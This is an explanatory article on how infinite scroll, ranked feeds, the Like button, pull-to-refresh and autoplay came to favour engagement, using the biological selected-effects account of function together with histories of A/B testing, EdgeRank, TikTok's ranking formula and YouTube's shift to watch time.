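# Engagement maximization in recommender systems: how feeds, autoplay and infinite scroll came to serve ends their designers did not choose

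## Intended functions, selected functions and side effects

Infinite scroll is a web page or app design that loads more items automatically as the reader nears the bottom. The older design splits a long list into pages with a "next" link under each one. Most social media feeds and short-video apps now use infinite scroll, along with software that picks which items come next.

Humanized, a small software company, built an early version of infinite scroll in 2006 for a news reader, and called the feature Humanized History. Matt (2006) quoted the company's reasons in *No more “more” pages?*, a post on the design blog Signal v. Noise. Humanized argued that having to click to the next page pulls people away from what they are reading and makes them think about how to get more of it. It also argued that readers often use the interruption to go elsewhere, which concerns the site as much as the reader.

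Infinite scroll saved users a click, but it also removed a point at which they used to leave. Suppose a company adopts it to save the click, finds that people stay longer, and keeps it for that reason. Some of those people are glad to stay, while others meant to stop twenty minutes earlier. Those unwanted minutes may be an intended function of the feature, if someone at the company meant to produce them. They may be a selected function, if nobody meant to produce them but the company kept the feature because of them, without recognizing that they were unwanted. Or they may be a side effect of whatever made the feature worth keeping. The same possibilities exist for the ranked news feed and for autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, and the answer may differ for each feature.

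### The terms

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees. It typically takes a pool of candidates, such as recent posts by a user's friends, estimates how likely the user is to click on each one, comment on it or watch it through, combines the estimates into a score and sorts by the score. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) identifies such systems in social media, news aggregators, streaming, shopping and advertising. It traces the modern ones to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, a method that predicts one person's taste from the ratings of people with similar taste. Unlike search, recommendation doesn't need a query, so it can show people things they would not know to search for, such as a news event they have not heard of.

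Infinite scroll and autoplay control how the next item arrives, while the recommender system chooses the item. Users experience these as one product, but a company can change the scrolling without changing the ranking, or the reverse, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other. Stray and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of social media as a whole also depend on content moderation and on the other ways people find things.

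Engagement here means only the behaviour that a platform's servers log, such as clicks, comments, sessions and minutes watched, and not the interest or absorption the word suggests in ordinary English.

A target metric is the number that a team is told to raise and that its managers use to judge its changes. It is often, but not necessarily, a measure of engagement. Subscription services depend on keeping subscribers, as Stray and colleagues point out, and current recommender designs handle such long-term outcomes poorly. Services funded by advertising often run one recommender for content and another for ads, each with its own objective. Knowing that a company wants to make money is therefore a poor guide to which metric a particular team was trying to raise. To find out whether a change raises the metric, teams commonly run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the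 changed version and the rest keep the old one.

Compulsive use is use that continues although the person wants to stop or cut down. It is not a clinical diagnosis, and it differs from heavy use. Someone who happily watches three hours of chess is a heavy user. Someone who opens an app to answer a message, means to close it after five minutes and is still there after forty is using it compulsively, at least on that occasion. The chess viewer has the higher engagement, and a log of minutes doesn't record whether either person wanted to stop.

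### Function as selected effect

Biology has an older version of the problem of telling functions from side effects. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hardly anyone would say that hearts are for thumping. If a function were anything a thing does, thumping would be as much a function of the heart as pumping.

The selected-effects account uses a trait's history to distinguish its function from its side effects. The function is the effect that explains why the trait persisted. Larry Wright gave the idea its basic form in his 1973 paper *Functions*, where he proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump. The noise a heart makes is a side effect, because it isn't part of the reason animals have hearts.

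Ruth Millikan turned this into a detailed theory in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, and Millikan (1989), *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gave a rough short version. A thing has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of the properties it copied from them, and if it exists because they did F. Neander (1991), *Functions as Selected Effects*, defined the proper function of a biological trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

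Millikan and Neander disagreed about what kind of definition this was. Millikan offered it as a theory of what functions are, much as chemists offer H2O as a theory of what water is, and held that it should not be tested with invented counterexamples. Neander thought conceptual analysis had a proper place in the philosophy of science, and defended the definition as an analysis of that kind.

If function depends on history, a thing can have a function it cannot perform, as in Millikan's examples of a diseased heart and a defective can opener. Two identical things can then also differ in function. Millikan imagined an exact molecular double of a person, formed by accident, and accepted that its heart would have no function because it was not a copy of anything. Similarly, two companies could run feeds with identical code. One might have kept its feed because people found things faster, and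 the other because people spent more time on it. On the selected-effects account, the two feeds have different functions, and inspecting the code would not reveal the difference.

Millikan meant the definition to cover words, customs and artifacts as well as organs, and product features look like reasonable candidates. Companies carry features over from one release to the next, copy them from competitors and drop the versions that do worse. Dropping the worse versions matters because, in the philosopher Buller's statement of the standard formula, there was selection for the trait "over alternative items" because of the effect. To explain why a company kept infinite scroll, one has to know whether the alternative was numbered pages, a "load more" button or a feed with an end.

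The *intended function* of a feature is what its maker or adopter meant it to do. Its *selected function* is the effect that explains why people kept or copied it rather than an alternative. A *side effect* is an effect that does not explain why the feature was kept or copied. The intended and selected functions can be the same, and for a simple tool they usually are. Millikan uses "function" more broadly, since on her theory a designer's purpose can itself give the product a "derived" function. Rival accounts tie an artifact's function to its designer's intention or to its present role in a larger system. The terms defined here can describe a feature that was introduced for one purpose and kept because of a different effect. An effect can be a feature's function and still be bad for everyone who encounters it.

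### Selection of and selection for

Hearts that pump also thump, so any process that spreads pumping hearts also spreads thumping ones. Sober (1984), in *Force and disposition in evolutionary theory*, used a toy to explain the sense in which natural selection picked pumping and not thumping. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and a good shake sorts them by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to be the same colour, with the smallest black and the next smallest pink.

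After the shaking, the black balls lie at the bottom. The toy selected the black balls, and it also selected the small ones, but they reached the bottom because they were small. A small green ball would have dropped just as far, and a large black one would have stuck near the top. Sober writes, "'Selection for' focuses on causes; 'selection of' picks out effects." In this case there was selection *of* black balls and selection *for* smallness.

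Sober (2008) gives parallel definitions for biology in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it do better on average than those that lack it, whether or not the trait is the cause. Early animals with hearts did better than animals without, so there was selection of both pumping and thumping, but selection for pumping only.

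A property can even spread while doing harm. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, mentions two standard ways this happens. One gene may have both a useful effect and a damaging one, so the damaging effect spreads along with the useful one. Or a harmful gene may sit close to a helpful one on the same chromosome and be passed on with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. Similarly, if infinite scroll and compulsive use were both widespread, that would establish selection of features that produce compulsive use, but not whether there was selection for producing it.

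In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two properties always occur together, there is no fact about which one was selected for by natural selection. Sober replied that selection for a trait is a causal matter, and that scientists separate causes from the properties that accompany them by intervening. In an example he borrowed from his opponents, a person who gets tipsy on scotch with ice can try the scotch without the ice, then ice water without the scotch. With hearts, one would ask how an animal would fare if its heart pumped silently, or if it made the thumping sound without pumping. Geneticists do something similar when they knock out one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

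The toy has no purposes, yet it sorts balls by size, so a process can select for a property that nobody involved has in mind. A feed's product team does have purposes, but it may be just as blind to some of what its choices favour. The comparison with colour needs more care. Being black has no influence on how far a ball drops, but compulsive use may affect the metric, because unwanted minutes go into the total like any others. If a feature raises the metric *by way of* compulsive use, then compulsive use is like one of the steps by which a beating heart keeps an animal alive, where pumping moves blood and blood carries oxygen. Otherwise, it is a side effect, like the noise the heart makes.

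### Three descriptions of compulsive use

If infinite scroll, autoplay or a particular feed ranking makes some people use a product compulsively, that effect may be intended, selected but not intended, or a side effect.

Keeping users on a service against their own wishes is an intended function of a feature if the people who made or adopted the feature meant it to do that. The best evidence is what they wrote when they made the decision, such as design notes, proposals, messages and instructions to the team. Later recollections are weaker evidence, though they can support the record. On the Masters of Scale podcast page *He invented infinite scroll and says he regrets it*, Aza Raskin, who designed Humanized's version of infinite scroll, says he considers it a designer's failure when users are asked to make a choice they don't care about. That fits what Humanized wrote in 2006 about interrupted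 reading. Neither statement mentions wanting to trap users, although the 2006 text shows that the company had noticed the link between paging and leaving.

Evidence of knowledge is easy to mistake for evidence of intention. A memo warning managers that many users cannot stop scrolling would show that the managers knew about the problem. Evidence of intention would be, for example, a proposal that recommends a design because people find it hard to stop using it. If managers kept a feature after such a warning, that would be intermediate evidence, and people could reasonably disagree about how much intention it shows.

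Compulsive use is selected but not intended if nobody aimed at it, yet companies kept the features that produced it over others because it raised the metrics they tracked. The record of which versions were kept, and why, is better evidence of this than what designers wrote. Relevant cases would be pairs of otherwise similar versions in which the one that produced more compulsive use was kept. Researchers could get stronger evidence from an intervention of Sober's kind, in which they give users an easy way to stop when they want to, leave the rest of the feature unchanged, and measure how much of the gain in the metric remains.

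Suppose a new feed adds three minutes a day for the average user, and the company keeps any change that adds at least one. If people were trying not to spend two and a half of those minutes, the feed would have fallen short without them, so the company kept it because of compulsive use, whether or not anyone there knew it. If the unwanted time was only half a minute, the feed would have passed anyway, and it is less clear whether that time is part of why the company kept it. Sober's definition requires that a trait cause success, and Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, argues that causing should be understood as contributing. On that reading, even the half minute might be part of the reason. On a stricter reading, which counts only what made the difference between keeping the feed and dropping it, the half minute is a side effect.

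Finally, compulsive use is a side effect if companies kept the features that produced it for some other reason. Evidence for this would include companies keeping changes that raised the metric just as readily when compulsive use did not rise, or dropping changes that raised compulsive use but left the metric unchanged. Compulsive use might even make companies less likely to keep a feature, if people who feel trapped end up deleting the app.

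A flat result is hard to interpret because opposing effects can cancel out. Jeler discusses an example of Sober's in which one type of animal resists predators better and another resists disease better, so both survive equally often even though selection is acting on both kinds of resistance. In the same way, a feature might keep some users on longer than they want and drive others away, and the average could stay the same.

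To tell whether compulsive use is a selected function or a side effect, researchers need a measure of it that is separate from engagement. They can ask people whether they wanted to stop, or offer them a way to limit their use and see whether they take it.

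## What the features were first made to do, 2005 to 2015

### Infinite scroll

Infinite scroll appeared in image search before it appeared in social feeds. In 2005, image search engines showed roughly twenty pictures per page. Hugh Williams, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago, who worked on Microsoft's MSN Search, looked through records of how people used those pages. According to Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, web searchers stayed on the first page of results for about 75% of queries. Image searchers did so for only 43%, and covering 75% of their queries took eight pages. One user went past page twenty before clicking on a picture of a chocolate cake.

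Williams concedes that the simplest fix would have been to put more pictures on each page, perhaps a hundred. The team instead dropped pages altogether, though "infinite" scroll stopped at 1,000 images. When a reader asked how he knew that users had been suffering, Williams replied that he no longer remembered the details. He guessed that the team had watched people perform tasks, timed them, and counted how many gave up. If so, the team would have counted finishing sooner as an improvement.

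The patent, which is closer to the event, supports his account of the motive. Farago, Williams and colleagues (2010), in *Object search ui and dragging object results*, which Microsoft filed on 14 February 2006, complained that paging through search results was "a slow and tedious task". They proposed calculating the length of a single page from the number of results, so that the scroll bar would give people an accurate sense of their position in the list and therefore of how much was left.

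On 8 March 2006, Microsoft released a test version of its Live.com search engine with infinite scroll. Windley (2006), in *Christopher Payne on Windows Live (ETech 2006)*, described a demonstration of a "smart scroll bar" that fetched results as needed, for web pages as well as images. Miksovsky (2006) tried the image search a few days later and found it much faster to navigate than Google's separate pages. Writing in Microsoft's *Windows Live Search* the day after the launch, a member of the search team acknowledged users' complaints about slow performance and an odd scroll bar.

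The version of infinite scroll now common in feeds starts with one batch of items. A script in the browser tracks how far the reader is from the bottom of the loaded items. When that distance falls below a threshold, the script requests the next batch from the server and adds it below the last item without reloading the page. Hanselman gives much the same description in *Infinite Scroll WebSites via AutoPagerize*.

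The threshold has to allow for the server's delay. If someone scrolls at 1,000 pixels a second and the next batch takes half a second to arrive, the script must request it at least 500 pixels before the end. Otherwise the reader reaches the bottom and waits, which brings back the pause the design was meant to remove.

Microsoft removed page links from image search because people clicked on them constantly. Its reason for removing them from web search was nearly the opposite. Matt quotes the Live.com team as saying that most people didn't click "next page", and that they looked at more results once it was gone. Scrolling saved people work they were already doing in image search, but in web search it got them to look at results they had been skipping. One commenter under Matt's post doubted that looking at more search results was really the objective. The doubt is reasonable, since someone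 who reads forty results may have found the first ten useless.

Aza Raskin of Humanized says he devised infinite scroll in 2006, and the Masters of Scale podcast credits him with inventing it. Microsoft has the better claim to being first, because its patent application and public release both came before Matt's post about Humanized, dated 19 July 2006, and Williams dates the idea to the previous year. Raskin commented under the post that people had pointed Humanized to Live.com after it came up with its reader. He called Microsoft's version a poor implementation of a similar concept, mainly because it replaced the browser's own scroll bar. If both accounts are right, the two teams had the idea independently.

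It is also a little unclear who at Microsoft deserves the credit. Williams names three inventors, while the patent lists nine and leaves out Craswell. The patent also covers a zoom control, a film-strip view and a way of laying a picture over its source page, so its list of names doesn't show whose idea the scrolling was.

The comments under Matt's post also show that people knew about the alternatives in 2006. One commenter thought the pause at the bottom of a page of search results was useful because it made people think about what they were really searching for. Another proposed a "display more results" link that would extend the page only when the reader asked. Humanized's principle was the opposite, "Don't force the user to ask for more content: just give it to them."

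The principle suited feeds better than search, because a feed has no fixed length and no particular result to find. By November 2010, Twitter was using infinite scroll and Google's image search had used it for some time, according to The Next Web's *Could infinite scrolling be coming to Google Search?* (2010).

### Facebook's News Feed

Until September 2006, Facebook users who wanted to know what their friends were doing had to visit each friend's profile and try to remember what had changed. *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company* (Ingram, 2016) covers a reunion of the team that built the replacement, News Feed. Team member Ruchi Sanghvi said the idea came from watching people click from profile to profile and trying to make that easier. Her colleague Chris Cox recalled early talk of a "newspaper" for the world around each user.

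Facebook's News Feed went live on 5 September 2006. It listed friends' actions on the site, such as adding a photo or changing their relationship status, as short items on the user's home page. Its companion, Mini-Feed, listed one person's recent actions on that person's profile. Facebook (2006) described News Feed as a personalized news aggregator that "highlights relevant information", so it may have selected items from the start. But according to Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook’s News Feed is 10* (2016), it at first simply listed stories as they were posted.

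According to The Washington Post's *Facebook now facing controversy*, the company said its feed would make new information easier to find. Many users objected to that. Arrington (2006), in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies*, defended the feed, arguing that nobody could see anything they couldn't have seen the day before. But looking at a profile takes some effort, and the feed now delivered news of a breakup to everyone in a person's network without their having to look.

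Arrington reported that a protest group, Students Against Facebook News Feed, was approaching 100,000 members within a day. Mandate Media (2006) put the membership at over 300,000 within a couple of days. In 2016, Cox remembered a group of more than a million. Facebook had a little over nine million users, so 300,000 was about one in thirty, and a million would have been about one in nine. The smaller figures are safer to use for the first week because people recorded them at the time.

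Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first told users to calm down and breathe. By the end of the week he had written "We really messed this one up", as The Harvard Crimson reported, and the company had added settings that let people keep certain kinds of actions, such as comments or new friendships, out of the feeds. Facebook kept the feed. Time found no significant boycott and reported that membership had risen every day since the launch.

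The usual explanation is that Facebook kept News Feed because the traffic figures contradicted the protest. Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*, which also draws on the 2016 reunion, says that the team debated shutting the project down but that overall engagement had doubled. It doesn't specify the measure or the period. Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch*, published at the time, gave a smaller figure, citing estimates by the traffic-measurement firm Alexa that Facebook's page views, flat for most of 2006, had risen by over 40% in a month.

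Even the 40% is hard to attribute to the feed. Facebook was mostly a site for students, who return to campus in September, and Adweek acknowledged the seasonal pattern. It also noted that the number of unique visitors had fallen between August and September. More page views from fewer visitors could mean that News Feed made people browse more, or that regular users had more to look at once the new term began. A comparison group of users without the feed could have separated these explanations. Adweek's figures also came too late to have influenced Facebook's decision to keep the feed, which the company had publicly committed to by 8 September, a month earlier. If data influenced that decision, it was internal data from the feed's first few days.

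The feed also helped spread the protest by showing people which of their friends had joined the group. Andrew Bosworth, another of the feed's builders, said in 2016 that the group "ironically served to prove that it was working."

Accounts differ on whether the team expected more traffic. Arrington thought the feed was "clearly designed to reduce total page views", since people would no longer need to open their friends' profiles, and he praised Facebook for it. Adweek said that Zuckerberg and his team had firmly believed page views would ultimately rise. Silicon Republic quotes a member of the original team, whom it identifies as Zuckerberg, as saying that they had never discussed sacrificing page views before the launch. The last two accounts are hard to reconcile, and both date from after traffic was known to have risen.

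### The Like button

Facebook introduced the Like button on 9 February 2009. FriendFeed, a smaller site that collected people's updates from around the web, already had one. Before Facebook added the button, a user who enjoyed a friend's photo but had nothing to say about it had to write a comment such as "nice" to show it. Leah Pearlman, who announced the feature for Facebook, compared a like to the stars on a restaurant review site and a comment to the written review.

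Facebook had been working on the button for about a year and a half by then. Bosworth later wrote on the question site Quora that a group including Pearlman and Justin Rosenstein had worked on it in 2007 as the "awesome" button. It was delayed partly by a worry that people would click it instead of commenting. A comment takes more effort and conveys more to the friend, so the button could have led to many clicks and much less conversation. According to Bosworth, a test resolved that worry by showing that the button did not reduce commenting.

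Facebook could use the test to check that another kind of activity wasn't displacing comments, which were themselves a form of engagement. The test didn't measure whether people were happier with the site or how they felt about a photo that nobody liked.

Likes were meant as messages to friends, but they soon also helped decide what other people saw. Later in 2009, Raylene Yung, a Facebook engineer quoted in eWeek's *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage*, explained that News Feed picked stories partly by how many friends had liked and commented on them.

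### Pull-to-refresh

Loren Brichter built pull-to-refresh for Tweetie, an iPhone app for reading Twitter. Its first version had a refresh button at the top of the list, where people expected new tweets to appear. Other apps put the button in a corner of the toolbar. Brichter later explained that this corner was the most valuable space on a small screen and that a refresh button seemed a waste of it.

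Brichter replaced the refresh button with a gesture in Tweetie 2, released in 2009. The user drags the list down past its top edge, and an arrow appears with the words "Pull down to Refresh". Letting go early cancels the refresh. Past a certain distance the label changes, and letting go makes the app check for new tweets. An earlier attempt had refreshed the list as soon as the user dragged it past an invisible line, but Brichter decided that people needed to see what was happening. He made both versions in one afternoon and adjusted the distance by hand until it felt right, without user testing.

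Twitter bought Tweetie in 2010, and the app's pull-to-refresh gesture spread to many other apps. Critics later compared it to the lever of a slot machine, since each pull may or may not bring something new. Loren Brichter, who designed the gesture, seems to have been thinking more about toolbars at the time. With pull-to-refresh and infinite scroll, a reader could load newer items at the top of a list and older ones at the bottom without pressing a button.

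### Autoplay

Autoplay starts another video if the viewer does nothing, whereas feeds and infinite scroll show more posts only if the reader keeps scrolling.

Netflix introduced its version of autoplay, Post-Play, in August 2012. As the credits of an episode began, the picture shrank, a countdown appeared and the next episode started unless the viewer stopped it. Netflix presented this as an easier way to continue a series. It also paused playback after a run of episodes to check whether anyone was still watching, so the company had at least considered that episodes could keep playing when no one wanted to watch. Netflix sold subscriptions and carried no advertising, so an extra episode brought in no money directly, but it could still increase revenue if people who watched more were less likely to cancel.

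YouTube began turning autoplay on by default on its website in early 2015. When a video ended, the site played another chosen by its recommender system, though viewers could turn the feature off with a switch beside the list of upcoming videos. YouTube said autoplay made it easier to decide what to watch next. A television series usually has an obvious next episode, but YouTube's software had to choose the next video, so autoplay gave the recommender system's first pick a large advantage over the rest of the list.

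In September 2013 Facebook began testing autoplay in its feed. Videos started silently as they came into view on a phone, and tapping one turned on the sound. Facebook told users that this was an easier way to watch video. That December it told advertisers that it had been testing a way to make videos more engaging, and that views, likes, shares and comments had risen by more than 10%. Some of the rise in views was automatic, because the videos started by themselves. The likes and comments are better evidence of interest, because people still had to choose to make them.

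### Convenience and use as documented aims

Pull-to-refresh is the clearest case of a feature made for convenience, since Brichter wanted to save space and chose the design by feel. Microsoft's image search is nearly as clear. Its makers wanted to spare people clicks they were already making in large numbers, and the patent treats time spent navigating as a drawback. Convenience was also the stated aim of the Like button and News Feed, but Facebook checked the button's effect on comments before releasing it, and the people who built the feed have given conflicting accounts of whether they expected it to raise traffic.

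By the summer of 2006, infinite scroll for reading was meant both to avoid interrupting people and to keep them reading. Humanized objected that paging interrupted readers and led them to leave, and the Live.com team reported, as if it were a success in itself, that people were looking at more results.

Of the three features, autoplay was the most likely to have been meant from the start to increase use. Netflix and YouTube justified it as a convenience, which it is for someone halfway through a series, but starting another video by default is also a direct way to get people to watch more. Facebook stated its aim when it told advertisers that it was trying to make videos more engaging.

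## How tests and target metrics decided what was kept, 2007 to 2017

Amazon and Microsoft had already adopted controlled experiments to settle arguments about their websites when Facebook tested whether the Like button reduced commenting. *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) describes an early case at Amazon, where Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a shopper's cart. A senior vice-president thought it would distract people from checking out and forbade Linden to continue. Linden ran a test anyway. The recommendations won by such a wide margin that Amazon hurried to launch them, and other sites later copied the idea.

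The vice-president's worry was a reasonable guess about shoppers, but it was wrong. When a company settles such questions by testing, whether it keeps a feature depends on how users respond and which metric it uses to judge their response.

### The testing cycle

An A/B test starts with a proposed change, such as loading the next batch of posts automatically instead of showing a "load more" button. Engineers build a working version of the change, and software then assigns each user at random to the existing version (the control) or the new one (the treatment). One common method joins the user's ID to the name of the experiment and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is the same every time. Users whose numbers fall in one range get the control and the rest get the treatment, so each person sees the same version on every visit.

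Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the change, so an outside event such as the start of a university term can't explain a difference between them.

Teams usually give the treatment to a small share of users at first, in case it is broken. Kohavi and colleagues describe starting at 0.1% and working up to 50%, with software that withdraws the treatment if it does significantly worse than the control. They advise running a test for at least a week or two, because weekend visitors can differ from weekday ones. Some tests need longer, because people click on new things out of curiosity and regular users need time to get used to a changed layout.

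At the end of the test, the team compares the target metric in the two groups. Kohavi and colleagues call this metric the overall evaluation criterion. They list "fitness function" as another name for it, a term also used for programs that imitate natural selection. If the treatment did better by more than chance would explain, the company usually gives it to everyone. It then becomes the control in the next test, so each new change has to outperform a product that already includes the earlier successful ones.

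Large companies go through this cycle thousands of times a year. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that Microsoft's search engine Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and that a simple change produces a very large gain only once every few years. According to the publisher's description of the book, their companies, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, each run more than 20,000 a year.

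### An invented example

Suppose a video app tests a new way of ordering its feed by comparing two groups of 1,000,000 users each. The control group watches for an average of 40.0 minutes a day, and the treatment group, which gets the new ordering, watches for 40.6. Some users barely open the app and others watch for hours, so the standard deviation in each group is 45 minutes.

standard error = √(45² / 1,000,000 + 45² / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.064 minutes

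z = (40.6 − 40.0) / 0.064 ≈ 9.4

The standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce between two groups this large. The observed difference is more than nine standard errors, and teams commonly accept anything above about two, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.5 to 0.7 minutes.

Very large audiences make it possible to detect very small effects. Kohavi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of users a test needs:

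n = (4rσ / Δ)²

Here r is the number of versions, σ is the standard deviation, and Δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. With two versions, the team could reliably detect a gain of about 15 seconds a day if the test had two million users, but only gains of about two and a half minutes or more if it had 20,000. A large platform can therefore select for effects that no individual user would notice. If the team found one such 1.5% improvement every month, and the gains compounded, average daily viewing would rise from 40 minutes to nearly 48 in a year.

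The test shows that the new ordering caused people to watch more, but not why. The videos may have been slightly better, so that everyone watched for 36 seconds longer. Or 1% of users may have watched for an extra hour while the rest carried on as before, which produces the same average. A breakdown by user would distinguish these cases, but it would not show whether the people who watched for an extra hour were glad they had or had been trying to stop.

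Experiments show "which variant won, not why" (Kohavi 2016), a limit that Kohavi and colleagues had already listed in 2007. Their 2007 paper opens with a British ship's captain who gave limes to half the crew and found that they prevented scurvy. The navy eventually made sailors eat citrus because it worked, though nobody had yet identified vitamin C. Similarly, a company may keep a feature for its effect on viewing time without knowing what causes that effect.

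A further test can sometimes find the cause. Doctor FootCare, an online shop, changed nine things about its checkout page and lost 90% of its revenue. Most of the changes were improvements, but one added a box for a discount code, which made shoppers wonder whether they were paying too much. Without the box, the new page turned 6.5% more visits into purchases than the original had. Anyone judging the nine changes together would have rejected the good ones along with the box. A harmful change can also be kept because it was tested as part of a successful bundle.

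### What tests miss

Companies also keep changes that do nothing. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of changes with no effect will appear to have one, and half of those will look like improvements. A company that tested 10,000 such changes would wrongly count about 250 as improvements. Kohavi and colleagues also warn against launching a feature because its test showed no significant difference and it seems harmless, since the test may have been too small to detect harm. So even at a company that tests everything, a feature's presence doesn't prove that it raised the target metric.

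Slow effects are harder to test for. A search engine that judged changes by revenue alone could cover its pages with ads and pass every test while driving people away. Kohavi and colleagues advise against metrics that focus on the short term, such as clicks, and recommend including predictors of long-term success, such as repeat visits. But the team has to measure the metric while the test is running, so *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes the overall criterion as something "believed to causally impact long-term objectives". A new feed that made people watch more for two months and delete the app in the third would pass a two-week test.

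### From EdgeRank to predicted actions

Facebook's staff at first adjusted News Feed's ranking by hand. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* quotes Chris Cox describing the early work as "turning knobs", turning photos up a little and stories from outside apps down a little. Cox and a colleague based the adjustments partly on angry emails from users and conversations with people outside the office.

EdgeRank replaced the knobs with a formula, and Facebook showed a simplified version of it at its F8 developer conference in 2010. An "edge" is any interaction with an item in the feed, such as a comment, a like or a tag. MarketingSherpa's *Social Media Marketing* and The Next Web (2011) both explain the formula, which multiplies three numbers for each edge and adds up the results:

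EdgeRank = Σ (affinity × weight × decay), summed over all edges

Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person who made the edge, based on signals such as messages, profile visits and comments. Weight depends on the kind of interaction. Decay shrinks as the edge gets older.

In an example with invented numbers, a close friend posts a photo. This creates an edge with affinity 0.8, weight 1 and decay 0.5, which contributes 0.4 to the photo's score. A less close friend then comments, creating an edge with affinity 0.5, weight 2 and decay 0.9, which adds 0.9 and brings the score to 1.3. If the second friend had only liked the photo, with a weight of 1, the score would have been 0.85.

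Everwas' *EdgeRank, the Facebook Newsfeed Algorithm* (2010) points out that the first people to react to an item strongly influence who sees it next. If someone's school friends are the first to comment on a photo, other school friends are more likely to see it. They can then comment too, which raises the photo's score further among the same group.

By early 2011 Facebook had moved to a more complex machine-learning system. Lars Backstrom, who managed feed ranking, told MarTech in 2013 that the model had as many as 100,000 weights. Affinity, weight and decay still mattered, but the system now estimated how likely the user was to like each story and how likely they were to hide it, and used both estimates to determine whether it was worth showing. EdgeRank, in its published form, had instead added up what people had already done with an item.

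Facebook also tested changes to the ranking, and Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reports two of these tests from 2013. The first tested "story bumping", which moved older posts back up the feed if the user hadn't scrolled far enough to see them. Facebook tried it on 80% of its employees. Likes, comments and shares rose by 5% on friends' posts and by 8% on posts from business pages and people with followers, and the proportion of stories people read rose from 57% to 70%. Facebook launched it. The second test put each person's posts in chronological order regardless of score. Engagement fell, and the engineers started over.

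Facebook's employees are not typical users, so the percentages may not have held for the public. Still, the chronological test is a recorded case of a company choosing one version over a specific alternative because of engagement, which is the kind of evidence the selected-effects account requires. Neither result shows whether people were using Facebook longer than they wanted to. With story bumping, people may simply have been glad to see posts they had missed.

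Many later systems score items with some version of the following formula:

score of item i for user u = Σ value(a) × P(a | u, i), summed over actions a

P(a | u, i) is the estimated probability that user u will take action a, such as liking or sharing, if shown item i. The company assigns each action a numerical value, which can be negative for something like hiding a post. A company can change what its feed favours by changing these values without changing the predictions, as Facebook did in 2018.

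TikTok used a formula of this kind. In December 2021 The New York Times described an internal document that engineers in Beijing had written to explain the system to nontechnical colleagues. It contained this equation:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

*What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that TikTok confirmed the document was genuine, but that the Times did not define the equation's symbols. The article interprets P and E as predictions from a machine learning model, and V as the value TikTok places on each action. Gizmodo quotes the document as calling the equation "highly simplified".

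A made-up example shows how much the ranking depends on V. Suppose a like is worth 1, a comment 5, a play 0.1 and each second of playtime 0.05. Video A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment, a 90% chance of a play and an expected playtime of 12 seconds, so it scores 0.84. Video B is half as likely to get a like or a comment and equally likely to be played, but its expected playtime is 20 seconds, so it scores about 1.17 and appears first. If the company cut the value of a second to 0.005 and nothing else changed, Video A would score 0.30 and Video B about 0.27, so Video A would appear first.

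Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you* reports that the document described TikTok's "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users. To reach it, the company optimised the video stream for retention, meaning whether people came back, and for time spent. TikTok also considered lowering the scores of videos in categories the user had already watched that day, to avoid boring them. To counter creators who had worked out what the formula rewarded, it penalised videos that asked viewers outright for likes.

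Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called TikTok's system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" in a comment quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to machine learning combined with huge amounts of data, highly engaged users and a setting where people are happy to let software choose for them.

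### YouTube's change from views to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow joined YouTube in early 2011, the search and recommendations team was trying to increase views. Its engineers had set a machine learning system to maximise clicks, and views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how someone searching for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would give up and try other videos. Each attempt counted as a view, so misleading people raised YouTube's view count.

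In *Stretch* (Wojcicki and Goodrow, 2018), a chapter of the investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, Goodrow describes what followed. In September 2011 he sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He argued that, other things being equal, YouTube should aim to increase the time people spent watching. This was a hard case to make at Google, which owned YouTube and had designed its search engine to send people elsewhere as fast as possible. The change would also cost YouTube money at first, because it showed ads only before videos started, and people would start fewer videos.

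Goodrow illustrated the disagreement by asking colleagues to imagine someone searching YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie one by the end. People from Google Search wanted to rank the one-minute video first, while Goodrow wanted the ten-minute one. He argued that YouTube's job was to keep people "engaged and hanging out with us", and that viewers who watched seven minutes of the long video, or even two, were "by definition" happier than those who watched all of the short one.

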